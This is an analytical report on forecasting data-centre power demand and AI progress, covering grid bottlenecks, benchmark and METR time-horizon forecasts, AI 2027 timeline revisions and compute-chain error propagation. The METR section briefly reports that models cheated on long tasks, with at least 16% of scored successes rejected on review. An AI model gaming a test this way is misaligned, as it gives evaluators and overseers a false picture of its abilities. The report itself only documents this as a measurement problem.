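A forecast can be right about how much power customers want and wrong about when they will get it. Suppose customers want 30 GW by the end of 2030, but utilities can connect only 5 GW a year from 2027. They will have connected 20 GW by the end of 2030 and all 30 GW by the end of 2032, so a forecast based on customers' wishes is 10 GW too high for 2030 and correct for 2032. Such delays lower the near-term forecast without changing the long-term one. That may be part of the reason PJM cut its forecast through 2032 but raised it for later years.

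McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025), at the think tank CSIS, wrote that over 80 GW of US data-centre capacity could come online by 2030, and that the biggest risk to this forecast was whether the power sector could supply it. High prices have so far brought little new supply, with only 525 MW of new and upgraded generation in PJM's latest auction. In July, PJM (2025) counted more than 46 GW of approved projects that developers had not yet built, many of them held up by permits, supply chains or changing costs. Buyers around the world are competing for the turbines and transformers that new gas plants need. Lahvis and colleagues add that uncertainty about future load also discourages investors, who fear building a plant for data centres that never arrive.

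Ascend Analytics estimates that more than 80% of new large loads seeking a connection in Texas will not have matching generation by 2030. Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*, lists turbine shortages, long development times and connection bottlenecks as the causes. Ascend's forecast of a 120 GW peak in 2030 is therefore closer to an estimate of what the grid can serve than of what customers have requested.

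The 80% is a share of requests, many of them speculative, so forecasters shouldn't apply it on top of a discount for projects that will fail anyway. Suppose developers have requested 100 GW, would finish 30 GW if power were available, and can get power for 20 GW. If that power goes to projects that would be finished, the forecast should be 20 GW, the smaller of the two limits. Applying both discounts to the 100 GW would wrongly give 6 GW.

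Some developers will avoid the limit by generating their own power. *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (Wilden, 2026) reports that Bank of America expects data-centre demand to exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030, and developers to rely more on gas plants and batteries at their own sites. A forecast of grid load would then be too high even if a forecast of data-centre energy use were accurate.

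### Opposition after the November 2026 elections

Local opposition can delay a project that has money, equipment and a customer. In November 2026, several candidates who had promised to pause data-centre construction won governors' races. Wilden (2026) reported in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that the analytics firm Orennia estimated 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, with the most exposure in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Cleanview separately counted 158.6 GW, or 41% of planned US capacity, in nine states whose governor or governor-elect backs a pause, including 88.4 GW in Texas.

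Most of that capacity is unlikely to disappear. The winners promised pauses until new rules are in place, not bans, and their pledges mostly spare the 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide (Thomas, 2026, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*). As of shortly before the election, local restrictions had covered about 20 GW but delayed only about 1.5 GW (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). The same ratio would put about 14 GW of Orennia's 191 GW at risk of delay, which is probably too low because a governor can stop permits across a whole state.

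Barkin and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis consider the forecast for 2027 largely settled. In the 20 states with the most capacity due that year, about three-quarters of it is already under construction. They see more risk in 2028, when they expect 62.2 GW of new capacity, close to 30% of it in Texas. The state froze environmental permits for data centres in September, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants a moratorium until the legislature passes new laws. If approvals wait for those laws to take effect, the freeze will last nearly a year. That could delay up to about 18 GW from 2028 to 2029, with a much smaller effect on a forecast for 2030.

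### Forecasts that change what happens

Planners, regulators and voters act on published forecasts, and their actions change how much load connects. The Texas forecast's rise to 368 GW strengthened the case for the governor's audit, which has delayed projects. Forecast growth has also led regulators to charge more for connections. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Virginia's new GS-5 tariff makes large customers pay, while they ramp up, for 85% of the transmission capacity they reserve. Fewer developers will go ahead on those terms.

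In PJM, high load forecasts may have made themselves less likely to come true by helping to push up electricity bills. The forecasts raised capacity prices, which contributed to a rise of roughly 17–20% in New Jersey's average bills in 2025. Bills then became an election issue, and some winning candidates promised limits on data centres. Nobody has measured how many projects this will stop.

Forecasters could allow for regulators' reaction to a forecast if they knew its size. Suppose 30 GW would connect if nobody published a forecast, and regulators block 0.2 GW for each gigawatt in a published forecast. If a forecaster publishes 30 GW, only 24 GW will connect, but a forecast of 25 GW will be correct, because 30 − 0.2 × 25 = 25.

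Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. In August 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve its backstop purchase of extra power supply, arguing that data-centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). If the purchase leads companies to build new plants, more data centres will be able to connect. Low forecasts can have the same effect. If planners expect and build for 10 GW, only about 10 GW can connect, even if customers wanted 20 GW. The forecast will look accurate, and the other 10 GW will appear only in the connection queue.

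## How forecasts of AI capabilities have been revised

Some forecasters predict the best score AI models will reach on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, by a given date. Anyone can check these forecasts within a few years. Others predict when a distant event will happen, such as the first AI that can do every job. So far, the only way to evaluate those forecasts is to look at how they have been revised. Most forecasts checked so far were too low, though several made in 2025 were too high.

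### Benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the prediction site Hypermind to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks. The table shows the two that test language models. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

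| Benchmark | Best score when forecast | Median forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters expected scores on MATH to rise by 6 percentage points, but they rose by 43. They had not expected a score of 52% until 2025, but a Google model came close to it three years earlier. Both outcomes were far into the tails of the forecasters' ranges. Results on the other two benchmarks, which test image and video recognition, were less surprising.

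Steinhardt had thought the forecast of 52% by 2025 surprisingly bold. In July 2022 Steinhardt published new forecasts for 30 June 2023. The MATH forecast proved slightly too high, with the outcome at the 41st percentile (Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower). The MMLU forecast proved slightly too low, with the outcome at the 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt judged that other AI experts had also done fairly well that year. People who had badly underestimated progress corrected themselves within a year, although two benchmarks are a small test.

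The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were domain experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate forecasting. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but their accuracy differed on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

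| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but still put each one below 50%. For the three test scores, the probabilities also depend on how finely the questions divided the possible scores, so comparing the two groups is more informative than reading either column alone. Google had published its 50% score on MATH at the end of June 2022, so most participants could have known that progress had just sped up.

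### The 2025 survey and its successors

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly close to the actual results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, respondents expected a score of 88% and the best model reached 81%. They also expected the public to pay more attention to AI than it did.

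Respondents' largest error was on revenue. They predicted roughly half of the approximately $30.5 billion in combined annualised revenue that the leading AI companies reached. Part of this error probably came from the survey's starting figure of about $4.5 billion. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) finds that frontier companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, which would put the starting figure nearer $6.5 billion. A forecaster who expected revenue to multiply by 3.4 would have predicted $15 billion from the lower figure and $22 billion from the higher one. By this estimate, a little under half of the error came from the starting figure and the rest from underestimating growth.

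AI Digest's survey for 2026 can't be scored until the year is over. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025. Because LEAP surveys its AI experts repeatedly, it should produce a series of dated forecasts from the same people, which most AI forecasting lacks.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its January forecast of the longest software task AI could complete by December already looked clearly too low in early March. It had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That looked wrong by the summer, though the case seemed more ambiguous on a closer look.

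Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic. Events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd has some stake in this conclusion, having argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but Todd's own predictions for the end of 2026 also proved too low.

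### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has produced the most widely used trend for forecasting AI. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and takes the average time of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

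P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the probability of success is one half when t = h. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model itself works on it.

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates gave a shorter doubling time for recent models.

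| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| August 2025 (Greenblatt) | 2025 only | about 135 days |
| January 2026, old tasks | 2023 onwards | 165 days |
| January 2026, new tasks | 2023 onwards | 131 days |
| After a correction in March 2026 | 2023 onwards | about 129 days |

The second row comes from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the next two from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every 129 days grows by a factor of 7. If a model had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, its successor a year later would have a horizon of about 39 hours on the first trend and about 85 hours on the second.

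The estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days because METR had enlarged its set of tasks. The new set left the trend since 2019 unchanged at 196 days. The correction in March 2026 cut the measured horizon of one leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from about 14.5 hours to 12. Like Microsoft's new treatment of leases, both revisions were changes in measurement, not in AI itself.

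*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. An error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore a safer basis for a forecast than the current horizon, unless the people hired for harder tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

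Progress can also speed up while the doubling time stays constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. So once their horizons passed half an hour, models had to improve faster to keep the same doubling time. Forecasters miss this acceleration if they fit one straight line through the whole period on METR's chart.

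By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and several leading models released that spring have no published figure. Cheating also inflates the results for long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes.

On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Forecasts that extend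 the old curve therefore apply mainly to work that a computer can check.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2025, forecasters mostly disagreed about whether to extend the long trend or the faster recent one. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In November, METR estimated how much one developer had sped up.

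METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing researchers and studying internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

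The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The gap could mean that the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later growth look too fast, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

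A forecast that extended Anthropic's earlier trend from October 2025 would have predicted about half of the following year's gain. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Readers can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and the benchmarks behind the index are increasingly saturated.

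### Forecasts of distant milestones

The research group AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, their combined forecast was a 50% chance by about 2060. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, it was a 50% chance by 2047. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so a large revision was reasonable, but 13 years is a big change for surveys taken a year apart.

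The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. Researchers gave a 50% chance by 2164 in the 2022 survey and by 2116 in the 2023 one. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, yet in 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2047, 69 years earlier. The wording of the question changed the answer more than the year between surveys did, which moved the occupation date by 48 years.

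Metaculus, a site where thousands of people post forecasts and can update them at any time, has a question on when the first "general AI system" will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test against skilled judges, assemble a model car, and score highly on exam questions and programming problems. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away, and by early 2025 it was 2031. Because assembling the car requires a robot, a user who expects AI to transform office work by 2028 could sensibly give a later date for this question.

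The AI Futures Project has published the best-documented series of forecast revisions. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Some of its authors did not think 2027 was the most likely date, and Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group later objected to substantial errors in press reports that it had postponed its predictions.

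The table uses two milestones. The first is the *automated coder*, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The later one is the *superhuman AI researcher*, reached when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

| Published | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
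| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors in 2027 |

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project. The figures come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

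Wiblin (2026) describes how many forecasters moved their forecast dates earlier at the start of 2025, after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, then moved them later in the second half of the year, further out than before the first revision. Anyone who had expected the dates to keep moving earlier would have been wrong. The AI Futures Project then moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, three in the same direction would happen one time in four, so the run is little evidence of bias.

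The group also changed the question it was forecasting. In August it announced that its dates now assumed AI would develop as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters had previously differed on whether to allow for government action. This change may explain part of any difference between the group's earlier and later forecasts.

Confidence in the August forecast proved misplaced. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used three methods to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The three dates nearly matched, which Kokotajlo took as some reason to be more confident. Less than three months later, METR published its assessment, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest,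 a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

The factor of 1.7 follows from METR's two main figures. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 at METR's lower figure of 1.3 and 2.4 at its higher figure of 3, so METR's estimate was less precise than the revision that followed it. The forecast also drew on simple extrapolations of several trends, which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The model, once adjusted to match a factor of 1.7, put it in February 2027.

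They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks forecasters updated too quickly. METR's assessment is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that an AI that excels at research will soon match experts in all other fields, where data may be harder to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. The first objection applies only to the 35–65% estimate, while the second would also weaken the 2027 date for an AI researcher.

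Several other people revised their forecast dates in the same two weeks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). They were all responding to one report about one company, so their agreement adds little to the evidence in that report.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027* with what had happened in 2025. Measured progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

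The forecasters muddied one of the comparisons by publishing a graph of time horizons that did not match their model. Actual horizons grew at 66% of the speed shown on the graph but 104% of the speed in the model. Forecasters who want others to score their predictions need to publish the numbers, not only a chart.

Progress later caught up somewhat. The forecasters estimated it at 75% of the scenario's pace in July and 70–90% in August. After METR's assessment, they calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, though this compares only one quantity. Their largest error was overestimating how prominent AI would become in public opinion, which hardly changed in a survey they had chosen in advance. Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey made the same mistake.

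Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought it plausible that fast progress in 2025 would lead to an eight-hour time horizon by that August. METR estimated that GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps. METR had estimated a time horizon of more than eight hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026, about six months after the date in Greenblatt's forecast.

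*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's reports on AI agents doing real work for their staff. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either.

Most of that gap exists because the two figures measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's normal work. But the difference in tasks does not by itself explain why, as Naam found, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company can't show whether the slower growth will last,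 but predictions of workplace automation based on benchmark trends will probably be too early.

Forecasts of job losses depend on adoption as well as capability. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Many AI tools now read scans, but US hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

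Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027 is the boldest company prediction whose deadline is close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance and criticized the prediction as imprecise and lacking intermediate milestones that anyone could check. METR found in October 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training models, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

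## How errors in power and spending forecasts pass into AI forecasts

Forecasters can extend METR's trend in time horizons without data on money or electricity. Some instead start from the inputs to AI, mainly compute, the amount of calculation that developers use to train and run models. They estimate how much compute developers will have in a given year, then what AI could do with it. An error in a grid or spending forecast can change their compute estimate, and with it the date they give for an AI milestone.

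### From dollars to compute

Companies spend money on chips, and the chips need power. Whichever runs out first sets the limit:

chips running = the smaller of (spending ÷ cost per chip) and (power ÷ power per chip)

Developers divide the chips between training new models, running experiments and serving users. Better algorithms multiply the result, because a developer can then reach the same performance with less calculation. Forecasters call the product effective compute:

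effective training compute = chips running × speed of each chip × time × share used for training × algorithmic efficiency

An error in any factor of the second formula changes the result in proportion. Errors in spending and power forecasts don't always, because the tighter of the two limits determines how many chips can run. Suppose companies have money for 30 million chips and power for 25 million. Raising the spending forecast by 20% doesn't change the number they can run, but cutting the power forecast by 20% lowers it to 20 million.

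### Forecasts that use the chain

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether limits on power, chips, training data or communication speed within very large clusters would prevent the compute used to train leading models from continuing to grow about fourfold a year. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit.

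The researchers estimated the power such a run would need by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training used 16,000 chips and about 27 MW. The 2030 run would take 5,000 times as much calculation. They expected chips to become four times as efficient, a less precise number format to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW.

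For its supply estimate, Epoch drew on growth projections from Goldman Sachs, EPRI and the utility Dominion, and assumed that US data-centre capacity would rise from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. It set aside 60 GW for uses other than AI and estimated that one company could devote about 8 GW of the remaining 30 GW to a single training run.

Subtracting other uses from total capacity magnifies errors in the total. If total capacity were 10% lower, at 81 GW, the power left for AI would fall by 30%, to 21 GW. BloombergNEF's July 2026 forecast of 118 GW would leave 58 GW, nearly twice Epoch's 30 GW, although the two forecasts may define capacity differently.

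Epoch AI later worked with EPRI on a white paper about training power, summarised in *Power demands of frontier AI training*. It concluded that the largest training run in 2030 would probably draw 4 to 16 GW, a range that includes both earlier figures. The two organisations are not independent sources, since Epoch AI's first study had already used an EPRI scenario. In *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, Epoch AI again found that the trends could continue. It named investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most likely reasons the trends might change.

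*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which underlies the *AI 2027* scenario, starts from chip production. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI data centres | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| H100-equivalents produced | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Total available at year end | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
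| Power required | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

Dean expected the world's stock of compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share to grow 1.5-fold a year, so that company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. By 2027 it would use about 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data, and about 20% each for training runs and serving customers.

Epoch's count can be used to check the 2025 figures. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by early January the world had over 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 GW of power. If Dean's chip figure covers the same chips, it was therefore too high by a factor of at most 1.2. The power figure was too high by a factor of at most 1.5. If Epoch's count grew 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold in 2026, it would reach 38 to 50 million, a range that includes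 Dean's 40 million.

Dean's spending forecast for 2026 looks too low beside Goldman Sachs's estimate of $1 trillion, though the two may count different things. Before component prices rose, Dean had also expected the cost of each H100-equivalent to fall by a fifth in 2026. If costs fell less, companies would have needed to spend more to get the same compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work for its projections to 2031, so any mistakes in Dean's assumptions may recur there.

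### How far an error moves the date

Suppose compute starts at C and doubles every D months, and a milestone needs an amount M. The milestone arrives after

D × log2(M ÷ C) months

A forecaster who overstates compute by a factor R puts R × C in place of C and gets a date that is too early by

D × log2(R) months

M cancels out, so the delay doesn't depend on how far away the milestone is. For the grid, R could be the 90 GW of data-centre growth in utilities' filings divided by the 65 GW benchmark, which is 1.38, or about 0.47 doublings.

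| Compute doubles every | Delay |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 months |
| 9 months | 4.2 months |
| 12 months | 5.6 months |

Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubles about every seven months. Newly added capacity has doubled every nine months since 2024.

Even these delays are probably too long, because 90 and 65 GW are increases in load, and both totals should include existing data centres. Adding the 47 GW of US capacity that BloombergNEF counted in 2025 lowers R to 1.22 and the delay to 2.0 months at the fastest growth rate. This correction applies only to forecasters who converted utilities' figures into compute. The 65 GW benchmark came from expected chip shipments, so forecasters who counted chips from the start don't need the correction.

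Errors in spending forecasts have mostly had the opposite effect, leading AI forecasters to place milestones too late. The consensus forecast for hyperscalers' 2026 capex was $540 billion in January and, excluding price increases, about $690 billion in August. If money was the tighter limit, a forecaster who relied on the January figure underestimated compute by a factor of 1.28 and placed milestones up to 2.5 months too late. The true effect is smaller, because one year's spending adds to the chips that companies already own.

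Assumptions about how developers divide their compute can matter more than errors in power or spending forecasts. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and serving users each took about a third of AI's power. If a forecaster assumes a third for training but the share is 20%, as in Dean's forecast for 2027, the estimate of training compute is too high by a factor of 1.67. That equals 5.2 months of growth when compute doubles every seven months.

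### Why slower growth matters more

If compute begins to double more slowly, a milestone that needs n more doublings arrives n × (new doubling time − old doubling time) months late. The table compares this delay with the delay from the grid error, which is 3.3 months for every milestone.

| Increase in compute needed | Grid error, R = 1.38 | Doubling every 9 months instead of 7 | Doubling every 12 months instead of 7 |
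|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.3 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 32-fold | 3.3 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| 1,024-fold | 3.3 months | 20 months | 50 months |

Epoch's 2030 training run needs 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in 2024. Reaching that scale takes about six years if training compute grows fourfold a year, but more than nine if it grows 2.5-fold, which would delay the run from 2030 to 2033.

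Annual growth in capacity additions has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The largest single sites show no such slowdown. Epoch AI finds that their record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined share started at 25% and grew 1.5-fold a year, the rate Dean assumed for the leading company, it would reach 100% in under three and a half years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. In the same article, Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's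 internal forecast for 2027 implies power growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in 2023–2025.

Larger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* contrasts xAI's 300 MW Colossus, which took 122 days to build, with Meta's planned Hyperion site of more than 1.5 GW, which will take four to five years. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that as much progress as in the first six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Money seems a less pressing limit for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

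### How much of AI progress comes from compute

All these delays assume that compute alone drives progress, but Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

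A forecaster who relied on training compute alone would have been badly wrong about these models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations by Epoch's estimate. If training compute had grown fourfold a year, a leading model in March 2026 would have taken about 1.3 × 10^27, at least 13 times as much as most Claude models used. The forecaster would have placed those Claude models about 22 months behind the trend.

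That comparison is a little unfair, because the trend describes the largest training runs and Anthropic's statement covers most of its models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The disclosure also casts doubt on Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, which will be too high if it relied on inflated estimates for Claude.

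*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. If compute doubles every seven months, effective compute doubles every 2.8 months. The grid error of 0.47 doublings then delays a milestone by 1.3 months, compared with 3.3 months without algorithmic progress. If compute doubles every 12 months, the delay is 1.6 months, compared with 5.6.

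Better algorithms also reduce the delay caused by slower compute growth. If compute's doubling time lengthened from 7 to 12 months, a milestone two years away would arrive about five months late with algorithmic progress and about 17 months late without it.

### If experiments need compute too

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending suggests why. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million H100-hours at 40% of the chip's maximum speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million, little more than 1% of the quarter's spending. So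 nearly all the money goes to other things, including experiments and serving customers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

To double software progress without adding compute, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour, including work done by AI. If it also doubled compute, it would need only twice as much labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this extra compute lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

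If the formula is right, an error in forecasting the level of compute leads to an error in forecasting how fast algorithms improve, for as long as the shortfall lasts. The table applies the grid error to a milestone that a forecaster expects in two years. It assumes that compute doubles every seven months and research labour stays the same.

| How algorithmic progress depends on research compute | Algorithmic gain per year | Delay |
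|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6-fold | 1.3 months |
| Greenblatt's formula | 4.7-fold | 3.6 months |
| In full proportion | 3.6-fold | 6.4 months |

In the last two rows, algorithmic progress no longer protects the forecast from the error, and the delay is longer than the simple formula gives. The delay also grows with the distance to the milestone, as it does when compute grows more slowly.

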